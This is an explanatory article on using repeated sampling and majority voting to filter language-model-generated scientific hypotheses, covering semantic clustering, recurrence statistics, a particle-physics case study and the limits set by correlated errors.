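# Repeated sampling and voting as a filter for scientific hypotheses generated by language models

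## Why does a language model give different hypotheses each time, and which of them are hallucinations?

A large language model is a program that continues text using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Researchers use such models to propose scientific hypotheses, such as a pair of drugs that might kill a tumour cell. Asking the same question twice usually gives two different proposals, and some proposals rest on false statements, called hallucinations. A common remedy is to ask many times and keep the hypotheses that come up often. Researchers who do this hope that hallucinations change from answer to answer while sound ideas recur.

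A prompt is the text that the user supplies, and a run (or sample) is one answer to it, generated with no memory of earlier answers. The recurrence rate of a hypothesis is the share of runs in which it appears. How useful a high recurrence rate is as a filter depends on why runs differ and which errors vary between them.

### How a model produces an answer

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a score z(v), called a logit, for every token v in its vocabulary. The softmax function, which Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, write out for medical use, turns the scores into probabilities:

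P(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T), with the sum over all tokens u in the vocabulary.

T is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when high and sharpens it when low. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. Many set-ups also exclude unlikely tokens. For example, Shyr and colleagues allowed only the 30 most probable tokens at each position.

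A language model computes the probability of each token from the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. The model therefore defines a distribution over complete answers, and each run is one draw from it.

The words a model draws early in an answer strongly affect the rest. Suppose a prompt asks for a drug pair, and the first name could be either disulfiram, a treatment for alcoholism, or itraconazole, an antifungal. The partner drug and the proposed mechanism both depend on which one is drawn. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) calls this path-dependence and notes that, at any temperature above zero, it can produce inconsistent answers to the same question even when nothing in the context explains the difference.

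A model's answers can still vary at temperature zero, even though the software then always takes the most probable token, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. The largest cause, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), is that servers process each user's prompt in a batch with other users' requests. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the sums.

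Many reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, don't let the user lower the temperature. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro offer no temperature control, according to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026). DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. In a test for *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), two identical requests to that model at temperature zero produced reasoning that differed in length by about 13 percent.

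*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes the intentional randomness of sampling from the randomness introduced by servers and hardware. This matters when counting answers, because runs that differ only through server noise will probably cover much less of the model's distribution than the same number of intentionally sampled runs.

### What a hypothesis is, and when it is a hallucination

A scientific hypothesis is a claim about how some part of the world works. It goes beyond established knowledge, and an experiment or observation could count against it. *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2025) follows the philosopher Karl Popper in describing discovery as a process in which scientists propose ideas, then verify or falsify them by experiment. Whether a hypothesis is true depends only on the world. Its plausibility is how likely it is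 to be true given what people know before the test, and its novelty is how much it differs from what others have already proposed.

A hypothesis can be justified by its source text without being novel, plausible or true. *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* gave a model 80 synthetic letters about cancer patients and asked for new associations. The model produced five hypotheses, all with fully correct justifications from the letters. The most novel one, which linked a second mutation to severe colitis in some lung cancer patients on immunotherapy, was rated low to moderate for biological plausibility. The two most plausible were rated low to moderate for novelty. The exercise could not show whether any of the hypotheses were true, because the patients were fictional.

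Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. They also mention a common alternative, which defines it as an output that is not grounded in (supported by) the training data or the prompt. The choice of definition matters little for simple facts, because a false answer cannot be grounded in the training data if those data contain only truths.

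The choice of definition matters a lot for hypotheses. Under the first definition, nobody can tell whether a hypothesis is a hallucination until someone tests it. Under the second, nearly every new hypothesis is a hallucination, even if it turns out to be true. The philosopher Charles Rathkopf makes this point in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* (2025), against a proposal to discard any output from a sparsely populated region of a model's learned distribution. Such a rule would throw out discoveries along with errors.

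A search can show whether a model invented a citation, but a new hypothesis has to wait for testing. So it helps to separate the hypothesis from the facts the model offers in support of it, which someone can check today.

A laboratory study shows how far the two can diverge. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 for drug pairs that would harm a breast cancer cell line and spare non-cancerous breast cells. They tested 12 pairs and scored each for synergy, which is how much the pair outperformed the stronger of its two drugs alone. Itraconazole with atenolol, a blood-pressure drug, scored highest, at 4.83. The better of two standard cancer-drug pairs used as positive controls scored 1.02.

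GPT-4's rationale for the best-performing pair was that itraconazole disrupts the cell membrane. The drug does this in fungi by blocking the synthesis of ergosterol, which mammalian cells do not make. When asked directly about ergosterol, GPT-4 answered correctly. The best result in the screen therefore came with a false rationale, but the team did not retest that pair, and one initial screen is weak evidence.

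### Can a hallucination be useful?

The study tested a view that Ross King, one of its authors, had already published with other colleagues. In *Genesis*, Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues (2024) describe a robot scientist for yeast biology, an automated laboratory meant to form hypotheses, run the experiments and revise its model of the cell. They call made-up references unacceptable, but think some hallucinations may be useful in hypothesis generation, as "probable novel hypotheses" that a laboratory can test.

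The argument relies too heavily on the word "probable", which assumes that a model's output is the most likely text given the input and the training data. An answer is sampled, so it need not be the most likely text, and even the most likely text need not state a likely fact about yeast. The argument is stronger if it rests on how many hypotheses a laboratory can test. The designers of Genesis plan to run a thousand cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day, and a laboratory with that capacity can tolerate many false conjectures, while one that tests a single idea a year cannot.

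The drug screen gives the view some support, since three of the 12 pairs beat both positive controls. But GPT-4 had chosen those controls, one of them scored −2.59, and the screen included no randomly chosen pairs for comparison. Six pairs had positive scores in a second screen, and the team found support for three of them in existing literature, so ordinary pharmacological knowledge may explain much of the result.

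*Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025) distinguishes "defective" hallucinations, which contradict established facts, from "intelligent" ones, which depart from reality but rest on plausible reasoning and offer something new. In *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*, Rodríguez Álvarez (2026) built a system in which one model speculates freely and another criticises the result using web search. Over 180 runs, plain prompting was among the weakest conditions on most measures, but the full system did not generally beat a model that revised its own draft. Rodríguez Álvarez concludes that the results do not show hallucination to be useful in isolation. This conclusion is tentative because the runs covered only three combinations of problem and random seed, and a language model graded feasibility.

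*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) tested how three methods of reducing hallucination affect originality in open models. Having the model question and revise its own draft raised measured originality in most models, by up to about 12.5 percent. A decoding method that subtracts the predictions of the network's early layers lowered originality slightly in most cases, and by about 8 percent at worst. Retrieving documents made little difference. These mixed results are evidence against a simple trade-off between hallucination and originality, though they apply only indirectly to science because the tasks were programming and story-writing.

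Rathkopf instead asks whether scientists can manage the errors. He calls an error a "corrosive hallucination" only if it changes a conclusion or decision without being a deliberate simplification, and if there is no known way to tell when it is more or less likely to occur. He argues that generative models can support reliable inference when the surrounding workflow keeps these errors under control.

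His examples are AlphaFold 3, which predicts molecular structures, and GenCast, which forecasts weather. AlphaFold's training penalises physically impossible structures, and the system gives each part of a prediction a confidence score. GenCast produces many forecasts from different random seeds. Features that recur across the forecasts count as robust, and outliers count as suspect.

That is very close to the reasoning behind a voting filter for hypotheses. The large difference is that untested hypotheses have no record of actual errors to compare with the spread among samples. Forecasters can get such a record by waiting for the weather, and GenCast's spread among runs matched its actual error well. Rathkopf is agnostic about whether general-purpose models could reach similar reliability.

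Rathkopf also defends his account against the philosopher Eamon Duede, who sees AI as a tool of discovery that suggests hypotheses, and holds that only later testing justifies belief in them. Rathkopf replies that biologists reasonably rely on AlphaFold structures before testing each one, because a reliable workflow already partly justifies belief in its results. On Duede's view, surviving repeated sampling is at most a reason to test a hypothesis sooner. On Rathkopf's view, it could also partly justify believing the hypothesis, but only if someone first shows that this kind of filtering is reliable.

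### Errors that vary and errors that stay

A stochastic hallucination, which researchers also call a confabulation, is a false or unsupported output that changes from run to run. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

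A consistent error is a false output that a model repeats in most or all runs. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) reports one in answers to a multiple-choice question about a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease. When the researchers shuffled the options, one version of Meta's Llama 3 changed its answer with the order. Another chose tetracycline every time, even though it has known risks in pregnancy and amoxicillin was safer.

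Voting can filter out errors that vary between runs, but not an error that the model consistently repeats. Over many runs, the share of votes for an answer a approaches p(a), the probability that a single run gives that answer, so the vote settles on the answer with the largest p(a). A model with no information about a birthday spreads its probability over many wrong dates. If the right date has even a modest lead over each of them, it wins. If no date has a lead, none recurs often enough to pass a strict threshold, and the filter correctly returns nothing. In the tetracycline example, p(a) is close to 1 for a false answer, so almost every extra run adds another vote for it. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that persistent errors call for external fact-checking or better training data.

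A model's answers can vary without any of them being correct. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The correct answer is 1, so no method of voting could have selected it from those samples. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 does get it right.

Ganesh and colleagues base a general account of hallucination on this contrast. They use the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where answers to individual questions change across equivalent versions of a prompt while overall accuracy stays the same. For each question, they compute the probability that two randomly chosen versions give the same answer. If the probability is at least 0.8, they call the answer "prompt-agnostic" and classify it as either a stable truth or a stable error. If it is lower, they classify the answer as randomness, even if the usual wording produces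 the right answer. Llama2-13B-Chat scored about 35 percent on a medical test under every version, yet changed its answer on roughly 60 percent of the questions.

The procedure picks the option that the model rates most probable instead of drawing at random, so all of this variation comes from the prompt. A hypothesis might therefore recur in a hundred runs of a single prompt and disappear when someone reorders the background facts. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of older open models, and how far it applies to free-form hypotheses is unknown.

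With free text, it is also unclear which answers should count as the same. For *The model student* (2024), Stribling, Xia and colleagues asked GPT-4 in 2023 to describe a figure in a real paper about HIV, and it invented the contents. In 24 repeats of the query, nine more answers described fictional contents, different each time, while the others asked for a description or denied having access. The model is now old, but the counting problem remains. Grouping all the answers that claim to describe the figure gives 10 in 25, whereas a vote that compares the specific descriptions finds no agreement and correctly rejects them all.

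### Three things called "reproducible"

Repeatability is agreement between runs with the same model, prompt and parameters. Reproducibility is agreement between runs under different conditions chosen in advance, such as other prompts or models. Shyr and colleagues take both terms from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration on medical software. They ran three models on 608 diagnostic cases with five prompts, 100 times for each combination, and neither repeatability nor reproducibility correlated with diagnostic accuracy. The answers of the smallest model, Llama 3.2-1B, varied least in meaning across prompts.

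Both terms describe text, whereas replication means obtaining a finding again from new data or a new experiment. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues did this on a small scale when they retested three drug pairs that had positive scores in the first screen. All three stayed positive, though the score for dipyridamole with mebendazole fell from 2.49 to 1.10. The same team ran both tests on the same cell lines, so the results have not yet been independently replicated.

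In their study, GPT-4 also repeated a hypothesis that no experiment had supported. After the second screen, they asked it what to test next, and one of its three suggestions was quinacrine with celecoxib. It had already proposed that pair in the first round, and the pair had scored −2.21 in the laboratory.

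## How are repeated runs turned into a ranked list of hypotheses?

A frequency filter starts with one question and ends with a list of hypotheses, each with a recurrence rate beside it. Building one takes six steps:

1. Fix the question and the output format. Ask for the hypothesis in a field of its own, separate from the rationale, and limit how many hypotheses one run may give.
2. Collect many runs, each in a fresh context.
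3. Vary the random seed and the wording of the question.
4. Merge outputs that state the same hypothesis in different words.
5. Compute the recurrence rate of each hypothesis, with an interval around it.
6. Keep the hypotheses whose rates pass a threshold chosen in advance.

The first three steps can change the rates a great deal, even though they look routine. Step 4 is the hardest, because the method was designed for questions where it is hardly needed.

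### From counting numbers to counting meanings

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced self-consistency for arithmetic and common-sense questions with one short answer. They showed the model a few worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, sampled 40 outputs, and ignored everything in each output except the final answer. The method then selects

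argmax over a of Σ 1(aᵢ = a), with the sum over all runs i.

The term 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if run i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for a. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the output, adjusted for length, did no better, at 74.1 percent.

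A program can count votes for a numerical answer by checking whether the numbers are equal, but two runs that propose the same hypothesis will rarely use the same words, so exact matching would give almost every hypothesis one vote. Wang and colleagues noted that their voting method needs a fixed set of answers, and that extending it to open text would require a good measure of whether two outputs agree.

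One solution is to let the model judge agreement. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) pasted eight answers into a single prompt and asked the model to pick the most consistent one. On GSM8K this nearly matched ordinary voting (90.2 against 90.4 percent with PaLM 2-L). On free-text questions about common misconceptions, it raised the share of truthful answers from 62.1 percent for a single temperature-zero answer to 67.7 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that accuracy on GSM8K fell with 16 answers because models handle long prompts poorly and count imperfectly. A more basic problem for a hypothesis filter is that the method returns one answer and no counts, so it cannot produce a ranking.

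The alternative is to group the answers by meaning and then count each group. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) set out this approach, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further. Their semantic clustering relies on two-way entailment: two answers mean the same thing if each one implies the other. The algorithm runs as follows:

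- The first answer opens the first cluster.
- A judge model compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster. It sees the question and both answers, and replies "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". It does this once in each direction.
- If the reply is "entailment" both ways, the answer joins that cluster. If it matches no cluster, it opens a new one.

The judge needs the question because "Paris" implies "The capital of France is Paris" only when it answers "What is the capital of France?"

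Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1 and computed the semantic entropy, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the share of answers in cluster c. Ten answers in one cluster give an entropy of 0, and five clusters of two answers each give 1.61. Entropy measures how scattered the answers to a question are, while a ranked list of hypotheses orders the clusters by their shares p(c).

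### When are two hypotheses the same?

The rule for merging similar answers can decide which hypothesis ranks first. Suppose 20 runs propose treatments for a tumour cell line. Seven propose disulfiram with copper. Five propose itraconazole to block cholesterol transport, and four more describe the same mechanism in other words. The last four also propose itraconazole, but to block the Hedgehog growth signal.

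If the filter merges too little and treats the two descriptions of cholesterol transport as separate hypotheses, disulfiram ranks first with seven runs. If it merges by meaning, cholesterol transport ranks first with nine. If it merges everything that mentions itraconazole, the cluster has 13 runs, which is a recurrence rate of 65 percent for the vague claim that itraconazole works by some mechanism. A reader who sees the cluster labelled with the cholesterol mechanism will probably attach the 65 percent to that mechanism, which appeared in only 45 percent of runs.

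Two-way entailment tends to merge too few answers. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1 October 1998" in some runs and "1998" in others. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the algorithm counted two meanings. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes a case where the test failed to match two accurate accounts of heating ice because they gave the information in a different order.

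The wording of the judge's instructions affects which answers are grouped together. *VISTA* (2026), a method for auditing models that answer questions about images, tells its judge to ignore differences in level of detail and compare only the core claims. That instruction would merge the two launch dates. It could also merge "this drug slows the tumour" with "this drug slows the tumour by blocking Hedgehog", even though a laboratory would test the added detail.

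Checking entailment in both directions for every pair of 50 hypotheses takes 2,450 judgments, so many filters compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The filters group texts whose embeddings have high cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) treats the largest such group as the majority and returns the answer nearest its centre.

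However, similar texts can contradict each other. "Drug X raises the level of this protein" and "drug X lowers the level of this protein" differ by only one word. The comparison also depends on how much of each response is included. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) compares entire free-text responses and truncates those that exceed the embedding model's limit. With hypotheses, a long rationale could dominate such a comparison or push the hypothesis past the limit, which is a good reason to request the hypothesis in a separate field.

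Clusters can also grow by chaining. Rodríguez Álvarez joined any two hypotheses with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 and treated every connected group as one cluster. If A is close to B and B is close to C, all three end up together, however far A is from C. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) uses a similar rule, in which a claim joins a cluster if it and any one member entail each other, but then breaks up the larger clusters with a second algorithm. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) instead places each answer in the first existing cluster that is similar enough, so the result can depend on the order of the answers.

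*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods with a human annotator, who grouped 100 answers to each of 131 questions, such as a request to name a piece by Beethoven. On questions with more than one distinct answer, two-way entailment agreed with the annotator on 84 or 85 percent of pairs, depending on the judge. Embeddings agreed on 82 percent with a strict distance limit of 0.05, but only 79 percent at 0.1 and 66 percent at 0.15. A limit of 0.1 corresponds to Rodríguez Álvarez's similarity of 0.90, although the scale varies between embedding models. The answers were only a few words long, and hypotheses that combine a cause, a mechanism and a condition are probably harder to group.

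How much detail should count when comparing hypotheses depends on what the list is for, so no algorithm can settle it. If the list is for choosing experiments, a sensible rule is to merge two hypotheses when the same result would count against both. Someone who knows the field can apply this rule by hand to the few largest clusters, where a wrong merge does the most damage.

### Fifty runs of a particle-physics question

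In some fields, the notation makes merging hypotheses from repeated runs almost trivial. One example is the Standard Model Effective Field Theory (SMEFT), which Hammad and Sanz (2026) use in *Language-Guided Hypotheses Generation for Sparse SMEFT Analyses*. SMEFT is a framework for detecting undiscovered heavy particles through their small effects on known ones. It adds extra terms, called operators, to the equations of the Standard Model. A hypothesis is a small set of operators that could explain why some measurements deviate from the standard predictions. Two hypotheses are the same if they contain the same operators, regardless of order.

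Physicists cannot test every set of operators. The largest fit Hammad and Sanz use has 52 operators, which allow 23,478 sets of up to three. Their program, llm4smeft, uses a language model to propose a few. It looks up stored results for the measurements in question, ranks the operators by how tightly those measurements constrain them, and gives the model the top ten. The model is Qwen3-8B, a small open model, further trained on 3,620 question-and-answer pairs, mostly from the SMEFT literature.

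To test stability, they ran the program 50 times on the same problem, which combined the decay width of the Z boson with the Higgs signal strength (the observed rate of Higgs events relative to the predicted rate). Each run used a new random seed and randomly chosen wording, such as "Z-pole total width" or "the Z boson decay width", and could return up to three hypotheses. They then repeated the test with the original Qwen model, without the extra training.

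The counts below are theirs. The intervals are 95 percent Wilson intervals, which for an observed rate p in n runs are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Operators in the hypothesis | Tuned model, runs out of 50 | 95% interval | Untuned model, runs out of 50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpB + OpG + OpWB | 45 | 79–96% | 33 | 52–78% |
| O3pl1 + O3pq + Ope | 25 | 37–63% | 25 | 37–63% |
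| OpG + OpWB | 20 | 28–54% | 24 | 35–61% |
| O3pl2 + Oll1221 + OpWB | 5 | 4–21% | 20 | 28–54% |
| O3pl1 + Ope + Opl1 | 1 | 0.4–10% | 34 | 54–79% |
| O3pl2 + O3pq | 1 | 0.4–10% | 0 | 0–7% |

For the tuned model, first place is secure, but second and third, at 25 and 20, could easily swap in another 50 runs. The intervals estimate only how often the model would propose each set if the runs continued, not whether those operators exist in nature. llm4smeft performs no new fit on the sets it proposes.

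A hypothesis's percentage also depends on the denominator. The top hypothesis appeared in 90 percent of runs but made up only 46 percent of all proposals, because most runs produced more than one. A percentage given without its denominator is therefore ambiguous.

The two models rank the hypotheses very differently. The untuned model's most frequent hypothesis, generated in 34 runs, was a set that affects almost only electroweak measurements such as the Z width. This set cannot explain a deviation in the Higgs signal, which was half of the problem. The tuned model generated it once. Someone who ran only the untuned model and kept its most frequent hypothesis would therefore have chosen one that could not explain the Higgs deviation, although it led the next set by only one run.

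Some of this difference arose before either model chose any operators. The program uses the language model to match the user's wording to its stored measurements. It failed to recognise the Higgs measurement in 17 runs with the untuned model and in 5 with the tuned model. In those runs it used electroweak data instead and left out the Higgs operators. Hammad and Sanz therefore claim an improvement in the whole system, not specifically in how the model selects operators.

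The tuned model's top hypothesis needs Higgs operators, so it was available in only 45 of the tuned runs and 33 of the untuned runs. It appeared in exactly the same numbers of runs, so both models apparently proposed it every time they could, and the whole gap between 90 and 66 percent came from how the models read the question.

The set the untuned model proposed most often can't be explained in the same way. Even if it appeared in all 17 failed runs, at least 17 more appearances came from runs where the Higgs operators were available. The tuned model proposed that set at most once in its 45 comparable runs. So the extra training changed which hypotheses the model tends to propose, as well as how well it interprets the question.

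Because a ranking depends so much on the model, some pipelines add a second vote across models. *Ensemble*, the documentation of a biomedical project, describes a pipeline that first finds the most frequent answer from a single Gemini model and then combines the results of several models.

Llm4smeft also illustrates why each run needs a fresh context. In a separate test, Hammad and Sanz falsely told the model that the operators it had just proposed were irrelevant. In two of four cases, it switched to operators that the data barely constrain, and the average Fisher information of its hypotheses, which measures how strongly the data constrain them, fell by about 98 percent. In normal use, the program stores the hypotheses that a user accepts and retrieves them in later sessions, so counting how often a hypothesis recurs across those sessions would partly measure the program's own earlier output.

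### How settings and prompts produce recurrence

A low temperature can turn a weak preference into near-unanimity. Suppose a model at temperature 1 chooses between two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p. The softmax function implies that at temperature T the first has the probability

p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)].

A 60/40 preference between two options becomes 64/36 at a temperature of 0.7 and 69/31 at 0.5, the range that Wang and colleagues used. At 0.1 it becomes about 98/2. A hypothesis that depends on the preferred option then recurs in about 98 percent of runs, even though the lower temperature adds no information about the question.

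Hammad and Sanz set both the temperature and top-p to 0.1. With top-p at 0.1, the software keeps only the most probable tokens, stopping once their combined probability reaches 10 percent. A token with a probability of 98 percent reaches that on its own, so the 60/40 choice becomes 100/0.

With these settings, a new random seed could hardly change the output. Hammad and Sanz attribute the rare hypotheses in their list to the randomness of sampling, but the changes in wording are a more likely cause. If so, the 90 percent means that roughly nine in ten wordings drawn from their pool led to the top hypothesis. The interval around that figure doesn't cover wordings outside the pool. The counts also don't show how strongly the model preferred the hypothesis. Measuring that would require runs at a higher temperature.

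The program also narrowed the model's options beforehand, from 52 operators to ten. This cut the number of possible sets of up to three operators from 23,478 to 175. This is a sensible use of existing data, but it makes agreement on a single set less striking.

Ideas that recur across runs can come directly from the prompt. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI*, Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues (2026) tested an agent (a language model that can search the literature and run code) on measurements of light-emitting defects in crystals. The agent read a document describing the experiment and wrote a research plan that listed candidate physical models. The team generated 30 plans with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30 with the newer Claude Fable 5 for each of two experiments.

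To merge equivalent items, they had another model sort the contents of each plan into a fixed vocabulary drawn up with a researcher's guidance. They then scored each pair of plans by 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), where A and B are the sets of items in the two plans. Two plans with five candidates each, three of them shared, score 0.6. The average score over all 435 pairs was as follows:

| Average overlap between plans | Diamond, Sonnet 4.6 | Diamond, Fable 5 | Silicon carbide, Sonnet 4.6 | Silicon carbide, Fable 5 |
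|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate physical models | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Analysis methods | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Papers retrieved | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Agreement on candidate models was much higher for silicon carbide, probably in part because the document for that experiment named three physical effects to consider and asked the agent to add at least one more. Nearly all the plans included those three effects and a fourth, pure dephasing. The recurrence of the first three mostly shows that the agent followed instructions, and only the recurrence of pure dephasing reflects the language models' own tendencies.

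Kleidermacher and colleagues then fixed one plan per experiment and repeated only the analysis, 35 times. The results agreed closely. With Sonnet 4.6, the middle half of the estimates for each physical quantity spanned less than 1.8 percent of the median in the diamond experiment and less than 0.06 percent in the other. But every run used the same plan and data, so a flawed plan could produce results that agree just as well. A hypothesis filter should repeat the planning stage, because the hypotheses enter there.

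### How many runs, and what threshold?

If a hypothesis appears in a fraction r of runs, the probability that n runs all miss it is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is 5 percent, ten runs miss it about 60 percent of the time and 50 runs miss it about 8 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once requires 59 runs. Research on semantic entropy commonly uses ten samples, and McCabe and colleagues show that these may miss rarer meanings. If the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third a third as likely, and so on, the rarest of five meanings will appear less than once on average in ten samples.

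The number of hypotheses that appear only once gives a rough estimate of how much of the distribution the runs have missed. The Good–Turing formula, which ecologists use for undiscovered species, estimates the share a sample has covered as 1 − f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of categories seen once and n is the number of observations. If ten runs give one hypothesis each and four of these appear only once, the estimated coverage is 60 percent. The tuned physics model made 97 proposals, two of which appeared only once, so its estimated coverage was about 98 percent. That figure applies to the narrow distribution produced at a temperature of 0.1, and a higher temperature might well reveal more hypotheses.

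More runs also make the rates more precise. Nine out of ten and 45 out of 50 are both 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval is wider for nine out of ten, running from 60 to 98 percent. Estimating a rate of 50 percent to within five points takes about 380 runs.

The counts don't determine where the threshold should be. Hammad and Sanz describe the hypotheses at 50 and 40 percent as stable secondary preferences and attribute those at 10 percent or less to chance, but they don't state a rule. One cautious rule is to keep a hypothesis only if the lower end of its interval is above the threshold. With a threshold of 50 percent, this rule keeps the tuned model's top hypothesis and leaves the second undecided. The threshold also has to suit the output format, since a limit of three hypotheses per run allows higher rates than a limit of one. Someone who sets the threshold after seeing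 the counts can choose it to include or exclude a particular hypothesis.

Whoever runs the filter should keep every output, including the failures. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) show in *Which Answers Agree?* that a record of which answers were right is generally not enough to determine how accurate a vote would have been, because the vote also depends on which answers agree. On one large benchmark, also recording how many runs gave no answer and which answer options were available cut the remaining uncertainty by more than half. Failed runs also affect recurrence rates. If 10 of 50 runs return no valid hypothesis, a hypothesis that appears in 20 runs has a rate of 40 percent among all runs and 50 percent among the 40 valid runs.

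## Why would a hypothesis that recurs be more likely to be true?

A hypothesis that passes the threshold is one that the model produces often. The argument for also thinking it more likely to be true runs as follows:

1. The model's training text contains evidence that bears on the question.
2. Many lines of reasoning from that evidence lead to the true answer.
3. Errors scatter, so each wrong answer collects only a few runs.
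4. The answer that recurs is therefore more likely to be true than its rivals.

The premises are fairly safe to assume for school arithmetic. The training text covers the methods, most problems can be solved in several ways that lead to the same answer, and mistakes tend to produce different wrong answers.

The reasons for trusting a recurring answer are weaker when the answer is a hypothesis. The published evidence on an open question may be thin or misleading. Sound lines of reasoning may also reach different answers, since several drug pairs might harm the same tumour cell. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces errors that recur across runs to gaps in knowledge, and errors that vary between runs to slips in reasoning. It offers no measure for predicting which kind a task will produce. Proposing a hypothesis takes both recall and reasoning, so both kinds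 are likely.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives two conditions:

- **Independence:** whether one voter is right carries no information about whether another is right.
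- **Competence:** every voter is right with the same probability p, and p is greater than 1/2.

If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1, because the share of correct votes tends to get closer to p, which is above one half. When p is 0.6, the majority is right 73 percent of the time with 9 voters, 93 percent with 51 and 98 percent with 101. When p is 0.4, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and with 101 voters it is right only 2 percent of the time.

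A request for a hypothesis has far more than two possible answers. The correct one then doesn't need half the votes, only more than any other. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a mathematical study of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, gives a bound for this case. If there are M possible answers and the correct one is more probable than each of the others by at least θ, a vote over n runs picks it with a probability of at least

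1 − (M − 1) exp(−nθ²/2).

Suppose each run produces the true hypothesis with a probability of 20 percent and each of 16 false ones with a probability of 5 percent. Users of a frequency filter hope for cases like this, where most runs are wrong but a vote over 100 runs picks the true hypothesis more than 98 percent of the time. The bound is loose and guarantees 95 percent only after about 510 runs.

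### What more runs of one model achieve

Runs of one model on one prompt meet the independence condition because no run affects another. More runs give a more precise estimate of how likely the model is to generate each hypothesis.

However, the competence condition may fail, and extra runs don't fix that. Suppose a model gives a false hypothesis in 60 percent of runs, the true one in 20 percent, and other answers in the rest. In a vote over 10 runs, the true hypothesis beats the false one about 4 percent of the time, and in a vote over 50 runs, about 0.03 percent of the time. Voting here does worse than asking once, and a larger vote makes the false hypothesis look more secure.

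The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general version of this problem as a tension between independence and competence. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses, so their errors are correlated. If we consider only trials with exactly the same evidence, the correlation disappears because the shared evidence no longer varies. But when that evidence includes testimony from a convincing liar, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right.

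The same trade-off applies to a language model. Its runs on a fixed question are independent, but the model may do worse than chance on that question. It may do better than chance on average over many questions, but its runs are then correlated because they tend to be right or wrong on the same questions.

### How many votes are correlated runs worth?

To measure this correlation, let s be the probability that a run answers a given question correctly. This probability varies between questions, and its average is p. The error correlation is

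r = Var(s) / [p(1 − p)].

It is 0 if the model is equally accurate on every question, and 1 if the model always gets some questions right and always gets the others wrong.

Now pick a question at random, run the model n times, and look at the share of correct runs. Aksu shows that its variance is

p(1 − p)/n + [(n − 1)/n] · r · p(1 − p) = p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)r]/n.

With m fully independent votes, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

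m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

At r = 0.1, 50 runs are equivalent to about 8.5 independent votes, and 1,000 runs to about 9.9. Adding more runs can't raise this number above 1/r, which is 10 here.

The correlation between runs of a single model could be much higher than 0.1. Suppose a model is right in 95 percent of runs on 70 percent of the questions, and in 5 percent of runs on the other 30 percent. The correlation is then about 0.78, and a million runs are equivalent to only 1.3 independent votes. Voting adds almost nothing, because the other runs will probably give the same answer as the first.

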